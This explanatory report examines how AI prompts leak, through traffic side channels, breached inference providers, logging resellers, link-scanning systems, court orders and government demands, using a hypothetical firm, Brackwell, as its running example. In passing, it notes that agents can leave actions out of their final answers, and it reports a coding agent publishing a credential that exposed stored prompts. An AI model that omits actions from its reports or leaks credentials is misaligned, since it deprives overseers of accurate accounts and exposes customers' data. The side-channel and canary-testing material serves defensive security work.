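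Batching worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried, and groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models were already sending more than four tokens at a time, and the classifiers still recognized their traffic with an AUPRC of about 99%. McDonald and Bar Or think the providers who batched at the time probably did so for efficiency rather than privacy.

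How well padding works also depends on the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that padding leaves an attacker with little more than the number of tokens in each burst. For GPT-4o, a classifier using those counts picked the right topic out of ten only 10% to 11% of the time, little better than chance. For DeepSeek's chatbot, which produces several tokens at once when the text is predictable, the counts were enough to identify 73% of medical topics and 55% of legal ones.

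In simulations, adding up to one fake packet for every five real ones usually made little difference. With one fake for every real packet, accuracy on legal topics fell to 12% for DeepSeek's API, barely better than guessing, but was still 39% for the chatbot built on GPT-4o.

Cloudflare added random padding to its AI service in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced defenses by August, and Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, which their paper doesn't name, declined or never replied. Its results for all 28 models predate these fixes, so they are a poor guide to how exposed those companies' customers are now.

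OpenAI pads its streams by default, but a customer who trusts the network can turn padding off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's developer documentation (*Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*). Brackwell should check that none of its developers has turned it off. The padding covers only the stream from OpenAI, so a chatbot built on OpenAI's service needs its own padding.

In *AI chat privacy at risk*, Paganini passes on advice that users avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, and choose models that don't stream. A VPN would prevent the person in Lind's hotel from seeing which AI service the laptop was using. But the VPN company could see it instead, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that observers can often recognize websites from traffic patterns even through a VPN.

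Turning off streaming hides the individual tokens but not the length of the answer or the time it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which researchers inferred the target language of a translation from the time the model took to answer. If Brackwell were translating its employment contracts into Polish, an observer might still learn that the language was Polish.

There appears to be no confirmed case of a criminal or a spy using these methods. Cloudflare had seen no attacks on its service except the researchers' tests, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone had exploited Whisper Leak. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who only records traffic sends nothing that the victim or the provider could detect.

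Agents will be harder to protect than chatbots. The padding that OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral adopted changes the size of packets but not their timing. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size information from their data, as perfect padding would, the timing and order of the traffic still identified a team's task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows down the answers.

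## How have prompts leaked from the companies that handle them?

Someone inside a router or an inference host can read prompts directly, while a network observer has to guess their content from the size and timing of packets. The customer can't see this reading happen. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, used canary tokens to detect some of it from outside. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings.

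### How the test worked

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained fake secrets that existed nowhere else. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists AWS keys, hostnames, web links and passwords among them. The AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). A thief who tried one would gain nothing and reveal the theft.

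In *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), each secret appeared in exactly one request, so if someone used a secret, the team could look up which request had carried it and what route that request had taken.

A route may run through several companies, though, so one stolen key doesn't always identify the culprit. Comparing routes can help. Suppose Brackwell sends four fake keys through two routers to two inference hosts:

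| Fake key | Route | Did anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Router 1, host X | Yes |
| B | Router 1, host Y | No |
| C | Router 2, host X | Yes |
| D | Router 2, host Y | No |

Someone used both keys that went to host X and neither key that went to host Y, so host X is the likely source of the leak. With key A alone, Brackwell couldn't have told whether Router 1 or host X had leaked it. The comparison can still mislead if one of these companies secretly passes requests to another.

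The type of planted secret also affects how strong the evidence is. A visit to a secret link shows that some system extracted the link and opened it, but not necessarily that a person read the prompt, because security scanners and link previews open links automatically. An attempt to log in with a planted password is much harder to explain innocently. Some scanners also test whether an AWS key works, but they have no reason to then create new users in the account.

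### Break-ins at three providers

Attackers broke into at least three inference providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July. The fullest account is The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest of these leaks, a thief took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived.

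The thief tested some of the keys within hours, then used them to list stored files and search for more passwords. The thief also tried to add new users, which in a real account could have let them keep access after the owner cancelled the stolen key. The keys generated tens of thousands of requests to AWS. On November 1 the thief began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to confirm that the keys still worked.

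One attacker may have been behind two of the three break-ins, because someone used secrets from two providers on the same rented server.

At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The 200 keys came from about one in 10,000 of Dragos's prompts, but those were all the prompts it sent to that provider in those periods. Brackwell could not apply either rate to itself, because its exposure depends on whether it was using that provider at the time. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled them alongside the bait, but there is no count of them.

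As far as is known, the thief used the bait only to try to get into cloud accounts. But someone who copies whole requests also gets the rest of the text. If Mara Lind's question about the price export had passed through this provider, the thief would have wanted the database password, but would also have obtained text revealing Brackwell's interest in Tarnbrook Valves.

### What three hosts admitted

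Dragos didn't name the breached providers. Three inference hosts have published notices of their own, which Cornelißen summarizes:

| Host | What happened, by its own account | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | One of its AI coding agents published an access credential, and someone used it to download stored prompts | Mainly from June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14, to three models |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections and could read requests during processing | To DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, from October 21 to November 8 |
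| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's official service | To MiniMax models; no dates given |

Together had collected samples of customers' prompts during routine software testing and put them in a private store on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together's coding agent included the credential for this store in code it added to one of the company's public projects. The downloaded samples contained five of Dragos's decoys, so Together was probably one of the three breached providers.

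A customer who asked Together how long it kept its logs might not have learned about this copy, because engineers had made it for another purpose. Together published its notice on November 21, more than four months after the last of the four main dates. During that time, anyone whose prompt contained a password could have kept using it without knowing about the leak. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

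For about 18 days, anyone controlling the server at Phala could read requests while the model was processing them, so the attacker didn't need stored prompts. That period overlaps with the largest theft that Dragos found, but the overlap alone doesn't show that they were the same incident.

### Resellers who turned on logging

Sellers on an *inference marketplace* can read prompts without breaking into anything. They offer access to models, and the cheapest seller gets the request. Dragos found sellers who set low prices, turned on ordinary request logging and collected the requests they received.

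The sellers appeared to be private individuals using home broadband. According to The Hacker News, one of them, in France, found passwords in two prompts and manually tried to use them to log in to Dragos's test servers. The same person later tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same Mac.

One of those keys had passed through a different router, which had no declared connection with the marketplace. Dragos discovered from this that the router was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

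A hidden step like this would defeat Brackwell's usual checks on a supplier. Its lawyers could approve the router's privacy policy and sign a contract, and Lind's prompt could still end up on a stranger's computer in France. The stranger would have no contract with Brackwell and might not know or care what the router had promised.

The team also traced about 2,000 routes between customers and models. McDaniel reports that several hundred of them ran through a system that nobody could identify. If that means 300 or 400, the share is 15% to 20%. An unidentified system may belong to a legitimate supplier that the router hasn't disclosed, but the customer can't check the retention policy of a company whose name it doesn't know.

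One reseller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Resellers can therefore alter prompts as well as read them, and the added text could change the model's answers and increase the bill.

Cornelißen cites Dragos's finding that some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys, which may also help explain the low prices. A company that buys this capacity could be sending its prompts through a theft victim's account, where the victim's administrators might be able to read them.

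### The lab that opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". Dragos's November 19 publication didn't identify the lab, but Reuters named it as MiniMax a week later, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

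The markings didn't stop MiniMax's systems from opening links. The higher share among marked requests might suggest that the marking attracted attention, but those requests may also have taken different routes, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that OpenRouter emailed customers to warn them that third parties might have read their prompts to MiniMax models and the models' answers. Test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent. A system that opens a link after five days must have kept at least the link for that long.

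Prompts sent to American companies that resell MiniMax's models set off the same visits. Some customers presumably chose an American host to keep their prompts out of China. One way this can fail is a routing error like Novita's, in which the host passes the request on to the model's developer.

A link in a prompt can also expose more than the prompt itself. Many companies share documents through private links that open for anyone who has them. If Lind asked a model to check the wording of an email that linked to Brackwell's price list, a system that opened the link could download the whole list.

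Two other events are harder to attribute to a routine scan. After the visits stopped on October 22, a program on another company's cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in prompts sent to MiniMax's models. Someone also posted the secret link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, 24 days after the prompt was sent. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

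The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) adds that the researchers saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region related to the links, but couldn't confirm that anyone there had opened them.

MiniMax responded on November 24, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), published by the anoni.net community, summarizes its notice. MiniMax wrote that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero data retention (ZDR), stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had deleted the stored links and turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it said it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

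This explanation is plausible for most of the visits, because companies do scan links for malicious software. In giving it, MiniMax also admitted that it kept part of the text of requests whose senders had asked it to keep none. The News International reports that MiniMax didn't comment on the Feishu chat or the attempts to download code.

The Feishu link is the strongest evidence that a person, not just a scanner, handled material from a prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this was a copy of the full prompt. But MiniMax acknowledges keeping the links, so a list of links would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint. That would be much less alarming than spying, but a link from a customer's prompt would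 still have been available to staff 24 days later.

A large American provider also returned to a link, as MiniMax had. It was still visiting the secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services routinely open links, so the first visit is unremarkable, but the later ones show that the address had stayed in the provider's systems.

### What OpenRouter did

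OpenRouter responded publicly on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), announcing that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is the address through which one provider offers one model. Dragos had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so the number isn't a count of proven leaks.

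The company also wrote that it had notified all customers who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's method to run the same checks continuously, and is tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back.

According to OpenRouter, the findings did not show any breach of its own systems. A canary test can't rule one out, but a leak at OpenRouter would probably have exposed keys bound for many different hosts, and the reported break-ins were at particular providers.

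By December 1, OpenRouter hadn't said which three providers it had removed. Cornelißen points out that neither company has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter can warn its own customers, but a business that bought access directly from one of the removed providers depends on that provider to tell it. OpenRouter acknowledges that not all the affected providers have posted publicly.

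Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, went further by stopping traffic to MiniMax and telling users of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. To follow that advice, Brackwell would have to search months of its own prompts for passwords, keys and private links, then replace each one. It could do this only if it had kept the prompts or some other record of what was in them.

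### What the test could not detect

The test detects a breach only when someone uses a secret from a prompt, so it misses anyone who copies a log without using the keys in it. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and a provider whose canaries were not triggered may still have had an intruder.

How likely a canary test is to catch a reader depends on how often that reader tries the secrets. If the reader tries each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and has copied *n* canaries, then

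*Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a thief tries only one key in 100, the chance of detection is 87% with 200 canaries among the stolen prompts and about 10% with ten. If the thief only reads the prompts and never tries a key, the chance is zero regardless of the number of canaries.

That last case matters most for intelligence gathering. AWS keys attract people who want to break into cloud accounts or run up charges on them. A rival looking for Brackwell's plans for Tarnbrook would have no use for the keys, and a professional spy would probably suspect them. The study is strong evidence that credential thieves read prompts, but almost no evidence either way about whether spies do.

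Three breaches among the 2,000 routes don't give a percentage of providers that leak either. Dragos tested widely used services but did not sample them randomly, and the routes aren't 2,000 separate companies. Routes through cheap marketplaces may also be much riskier than the ones most large companies use.

Commercial interest is another reason for care. Dragos sells security services, and McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for keeping secrets out of prompts. McDaniel writes that, as far as the researchers could tell, no person was involved in testing the stolen secrets. That may be true of the AWS keys in the largest breach, but the reseller in France typed login attempts by hand. The core of the study has support beyond Dragos's word. Together confirmed that someone had taken five of the decoys, MiniMax confirmed that its system had opened links, and Phala and Novita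 each reported an incident.

### Setting canaries at Brackwell

Dragos recommends that developers put canary credentials in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a security incident. Brackwell could do this with fewer than two million by putting a different fake key in each project folder that an agent reads and on each route. It would also need a private list of where each key went. If that list ended up in a prompt, a thief could use it to avoid the fake keys.

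The keys should open an empty account, as Dragos's did. Sending canaries more often also improves the chance of detecting a theft. If an attacker copies traffic for two hours in one day, a single canary sent at a random time that day has a one-in-twelve chance of being copied. If one were sent every hour, the attacker would copy two, though the theft would still go unnoticed unless the attacker used the keys.

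To catch a rival instead of a credential thief, Brackwell would need different bait, such as a link to a document named after the Tarnbrook offer. A rival might well open the link, but a security scanner might too, so Brackwell would have to check who visited, when, and what they did next before accusing anyone. A careful reader could also learn of the offer from the document's name without opening the link.

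Customers can also use canaries to test a supplier's promises. Dragos advises them to choose which companies a router sends their prompts to, and to check that changing a privacy setting changes where requests go. According to Dragos, sending prompts directly to the service's provider creates the least exposure, though the provider can still suffer a breach or share data.

### Open storage at 302.ai

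In October 2026 the security news outlet Cybernews found a storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai open to the internet. It contained 17.6 million files, or 22.7 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). More than 144,000 of the files, under 1% of the total, were AI chat logs containing personal information. That is far more conversations than the about 200 baited requests in the largest theft that Dragos found.

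Dragos proved that someone stole prompts but couldn't determine how many were real. Cybernews could count the exposed files, but nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor opened them. A canary in one of those chat logs would have revealed a thief who used it, but not that the storage was open.

The files also included customer support logs about sex dolls. People who wrote to that support desk may never have heard of 302.ai. If Brackwell used a chatbot to answer its customers, the company that ran the chatbot could leak Brackwell's records in the same way, along with questions from customers who had never chosen to use AI.

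## Can a provider, a court or a government use a customer's prompts?

Once a provider has lawfully received a prompt, it can be used without being stolen. What the provider may do with it depends mostly on the contract, and the customer usually can't tell whether the provider complies.

| Use by the provider | Usual terms for business customers | What the customer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on prompts | Forbidden unless the customer opts in | A later model repeats an invented phrase that appeared only in the prompts |
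| Studying prompts in aggregate | Varies with the product and sales channel | Only what the provider publishes |
| Having people read prompts | Often allowed for abuse checks | Nothing, unless a reader uses a canary token |
| Acting on what prompts reveal | Allowed for stopping abuse and obeying the law; a confidentiality clause normally rules out competing use | A ban, or a rival product whose origin is hard to prove |

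OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it doesn't train on business customers' inputs or outputs by default. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI does train on consumers' prompts and uploaded files unless they opt out, and that content it has already de-identified may stay in the training data after a user asks for deletion. If Mara Lind asks a question about Tarnbrook from a personal account, Brackwell's business contract doesn't protect that question.

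Checking whether a later model repeats an invented phrase is a weak test of whether someone trained on it. If the model repeats the phrase, someone probably did, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both use de-identified data for economic research. The data come from their consumer services and direct APIs, and exclude customers who reach the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. For example, OpenAI estimated from a random sample of anonymized conversations that nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing advanced science with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026).

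A reader can't learn anything about any one laboratory from a total that large, but might from a count for a very narrow subject. If only two people are working on a technique, the conversations about it are probably theirs.

Kahn also writes that the leading vendors' policies deny them direct access to business customers' prompts. This is too broad, because OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and AWS may have people review prompts sent to Claude Fable 5.2.

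### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, two mathematicians had reason to wonder whether OpenAI had used their prompts. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A famous question about these equations was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed, called a blowup. OpenAI's proof showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

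Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had been using smooth forces to study the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity. Throughout the project, they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Scientific American reports that they thought these prompts were private.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, the pair got their Euler result on August 15. Buckmaster writes that by September 3 Alpöge had received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress. When OpenAI told Buckmaster on September 6 that its own proof used a force, he saw this as "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach.

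Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI didn't answer the question about training but told him that the model didn't look up user data, according to his account quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He added that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

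OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1 its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous math questions. They set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. Groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some with an outside force and some without. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

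OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said it could not "rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. The next day, however, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

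Both statements can be true. The first covers everything the pair had ever done with OpenAI's products, while the second covers one person's prompts to one tool since about July 9, a period that includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts.

The use of a force is weaker evidence of copying than it first seems. The official problem can be solved with or without one, and a company that tries every version will publish whichever works. The underlying method, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, was also public, and OpenAI's paper cites their research (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the method there.

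OpenAI admits that a rumor prompted the effort. A competitor that hears someone has solved a problem can direct its computing power there, even if it learns nothing about how they did it. Similarly, a rival that heard Brackwell was about to buy a valve maker could start looking for the target without seeing any prompts.

### What could settle such a case

A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Other records could:

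| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The plan and training setting for each Codex session | Whether OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the drafts |
| A search of the training data for unusual passages from the drafts | Whether the model had learned from them |
| Records of who opened the two accounts | Whether an employee read the prompts |
| The agents' complete logs | When they first tried a smooth force, and what led them to it |
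| A repeat of the work by a model trained only on older data | Whether the model could find the proof without the drafts |

TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* says the first and fourth would help settle the case. Live Science says it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as a consumer or under an enterprise agreement. If the terms excluded the drafts from training, OpenAI could have trained on them only by breaking those terms, but terms that allowed training would not show that OpenAI had trained on the drafts.

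Removing the account name from a draft leaves its equations intact, so an investigator could search the training data for them. But a model may learn from a summary or rewritten version that the search would miss. Repeating the work with a model trained only on older data would be expensive, since OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. If that model failed, the result would prove little, because the model might be weaker in other ways.

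Comparing the proofs could help if they shared an odd step or mistake that appears in no published paper. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and that its agents' Euler result used no force while the pair's did.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. No public evidence shows that the company used the prompts, but outsiders can't rule it out. A business in the same position would at least have a contract to sue under, but to win, it would probably need a court order to open the provider's records.

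### "Paying twice" for AI

Two chief executives had already warned companies that AI providers could learn too much from them. According to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft introduced the "reverse information paradox" in a post on July 12, 2026. The original paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is a problem for sellers of information. Buyers want to see the information before paying, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay.

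Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer is the one who gives information away. A model becomes more useful as a company feeds it more of its own knowledge, so the company gives up know-how as well as money. He calls the prompts, tool use and corrections that staff leave behind "exhaust", and considers corrections especially valuable. TNW's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* quotes him as saying that corrections contain "the kind of knowledge a competitor could never buy".

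Suppose a model drafts a quotation for Brackwell, and Lind replies that the company never accepts a margin below 18% on castings. A rival who read that correction would learn a rule it would otherwise have to infer from many lost bids.

Alex Karp of Palantir made a similar complaint in CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). He said businesses feared that AI companies would take their "alpha", a finance term he uses for whatever gives a company its edge. He wanted customers to be able to ask whether the AI company planned to enter their business, and also, "Who owns the data? Where is it cached? Are the prompts secure?"

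Nadella and Karp both run companies that sell an alternative. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft offers the private cloud environments and model-switching software that Nadella recommends. Palantir sells a software layer that sits between a company's data and whichever model it uses. Karp, who was on CNBC to discuss a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I'm profiting from this, right?" about customers' distrust.

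Microsoft also has a stake in the companies Nadella warns about. It has invested billions in OpenAI, and Quartz (2026) reports that it committed $5 billion to Anthropic. Customers who took Nadella's advice and bought Microsoft's products would still be trusting an outside company with the data their AI use generates.

These interests don't make the argument wrong. Origin, which sells software that records employees' AI use, tested part of it in *How Much 'Alpha' Lives in Your AI Traces?* The test used real prompts from Origin's own staff, whereas most of the studies described earlier used web searches, Slack messages or public records. Origin sampled 200 sessions from one month, containing about 4,000 prompts, and gave them to GPT-5.4, which had no other information about the company. It asked the model to state private rules that Origin follows, then checked each claim against internal evidence.

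| What the model saw | Claims | Confirmed as true and private |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts as well | 12 | 7 |
| Completions as well | 8 | 6 |
| Tool calls as well | 9 | 7 |
| Activity on the computer as well | 12 | 10 |

In a separate run, prompts from only five sessions yielded three confirmed rules. One rule from the experiment described how Origin releases software to a few machines before the rest. Another model, given only that description, wrote a program that chose the same machines as Origin's real system, though it missed one unusual case.

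This is good evidence that ordinary prompts can reveal how a company works. But the differences between 7 of 12 and 10 of 12 could easily be chance, and Origin graded the answers itself. A software company also explains more of its methods to coding agents than a pump maker would. The test didn't cover whether any provider reads prompts this way.

The providers' main reply is that they promise not to train on business data. Even Fortune's *Alex Karp was right* (2026), a commentary siding with Karp, acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic make this promise to commercial customers. If they keep it, a business customer's corrections aren't used to train the model, and the remaining concerns are review, aggregate study and misuse by people inside the provider.

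Kahn found no evidence that AI companies were stealing customers' know-how in the way Karp suggested, and thought them unlikely to go into farming or jet manufacturing. Software companies have more reason to worry. The design company Figma was working with Anthropic on a design tool when, in Figma's view, Anthropic's product turned out to compete with it more directly than Anthropic had indicated. Anthropic's chief product officer sat on Figma's board at the time. Anthropic could have learned Figma's plans through that relationship without reading prompt logs, so the case is weak evidence about whether providers use customers' prompts.

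A second allegation does concern customer data. The investor Jason Calacanis says Anthropic used data from Cursor, a coding assistant that relied heavily on Claude, to develop Claude Code. Kahn treats the claim as unproven and notes that Calacanis was an early backer of Palantir. Anthropic would have known from Cursor's bills alone that coding assistants were a large market.

### Court orders to keep and produce chats

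A court can override a provider's promise to delete. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright lawsuit, the newspaper wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether the chatbot reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan for small businesses and ordinary API use. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

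In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, which entitled the plaintiffs to the whole sample, under a protective order restricting who could see it.

OpenAI had tens of billions of consumer conversations to sample from. If the total was 20 billion, each conversation had a one-in-1,000 chance of being included in a sample of 20 million. An employee with 500 conversations in that pool would have had a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one selected. Removing names from a selected conversation would not necessarily hide a project described in it.

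OpenAI was a party to this lawsuit, which made its logs an obvious target. In most business disputes, an opponent would instead ask Brackwell for its own copies of its prompt logs. American courts generally require each side to produce relevant documents under its control, including prompt logs.

### Are AI chats privileged?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. A separate rule protects "work product", material prepared for a lawsuit. Two federal courts considered AI chats in February 2026 and reached different results.

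In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare reports about a possible defense and later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the reports. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, that the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' data to others, including government authorities, and that the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Rakoff left open whether the ruling might have been different if they had.

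The government didn't need Anthropic's copy. Agents had found the documents when they searched the defendant's property and seized his devices.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the other side demanded records of that use. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to hand them over. He treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, and held that she hadn't given up work-product protection by using it, because she hadn't disclosed the material to her opponent or made it likely that her opponent would get it.

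The woman prepared her material while acting as her own lawyer, whereas the defendant had lawyers but prepared the material without their instructions. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere. At Brackwell, a lawyer's prompts about a lawsuit would probably have a stronger claim to protection than a manager's prompts asking a chatbot whether the company was likely to lose. A business contract that kept the prompts confidential might also answer one of Rakoff's objections, though not the others.

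### What governments can demand

A law that allows the authorities to demand data doesn't show that they have used it to obtain prompts.

| Power | What it allows | Public evidence of use on AI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| US search warrants under the Stored Communications Act | Investigators can obtain stored content from a provider | At least one warrant to OpenAI |
| US national-security orders | Secret collection, usually with a ban on telling the customer | No known case |
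| EU production orders | A member state's authorities can order data directly from a provider's EU representative | No known case |
| China's intelligence and data-security laws | Authorities can require organizations to assist and supply data | No known case |

The American warrant came from an investigation into child-abuse websites. Forbes reported in October 2025 that a suspect had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT, one of them about Sherlock Holmes. Investigators then asked OpenAI for information about the account that sent them. A prompt can therefore help investigators look for a person even if it has nothing to do with the crime.

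Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data it controls wherever the data is stored, including prompts held in Europe. European privacy law restricts transfers made solely because a foreign court or authority has ordered them, so the provider may face conflicting duties. If Brackwell chose a European storage region to keep its prompts from US investigators, it would also need to check who controls the provider.

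The EU's system of production orders began to apply in August 2026. A provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content are limited to more serious offenses and need a judge's approval. The rules cover services that store data for their users. That probably includes chatbots that save conversations, but no court appears to have decided this.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support intelligence work, and its Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or state-security agencies need data. The public has no reliable way to learn how often either law is used, so the lack of a known case offers little reassurance. MiniMax's systems opened links from customers' prompts, but no published evidence connects this to a government demand.

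Exposure under these laws depends on who holds the prompts, and the model's country of origin can be a poor guide to that. When an American host runs a Chinese model on its own machines, the model's developer has no prompts to hand over. But after a routing error like Novita's, the customer may not know that Chinese law applies to a copy of its prompts.

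## How can an organization monitor its AI use without building a store of secrets?

Providers, courts and governments may all end up with copies of Brackwell's prompts, but Brackwell also has good reasons to keep its own. Suppose that in March 2027 its lawyers learn that a rival bidder for Tarnbrook Valves knew in January that Brackwell would pay up to £47 million. An investigator would want to know who put that figure in a prompt, which companies received it, and whether an agent sent it anywhere else. With complete logs, the investigator might find all of this in minutes by searching for "47 million".

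Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Prompt Logging* describes security software that records the prompts employees send to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The company recommends it for detecting data theft, reconstructing incidents and complying with rules on AI use. Logs also let an organization review an agent's actions, including any the agent left out of its final answer. In a dispute like Buckmaster's with OpenAI, a customer's own dated log would help prove what it sent and when.

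But an intruder could run the same search. So could a manager who wanted to know which employees had asked about redundancy pay, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask a court to make Brackwell run it. Brackwell's log may also hold more than any one provider's, because it can combine prompts sent to all of them. Monitoring can itself cause a leak, as it did when MiniMax's security system opened private links from customers' prompts.

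### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. This category probably includes software that ranks Brackwell's job applicants but is unlikely to include a chatbot that edits its emails.

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require companies to keep the text of prompts. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events" that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

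Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the Act's requirement that providers keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control and apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

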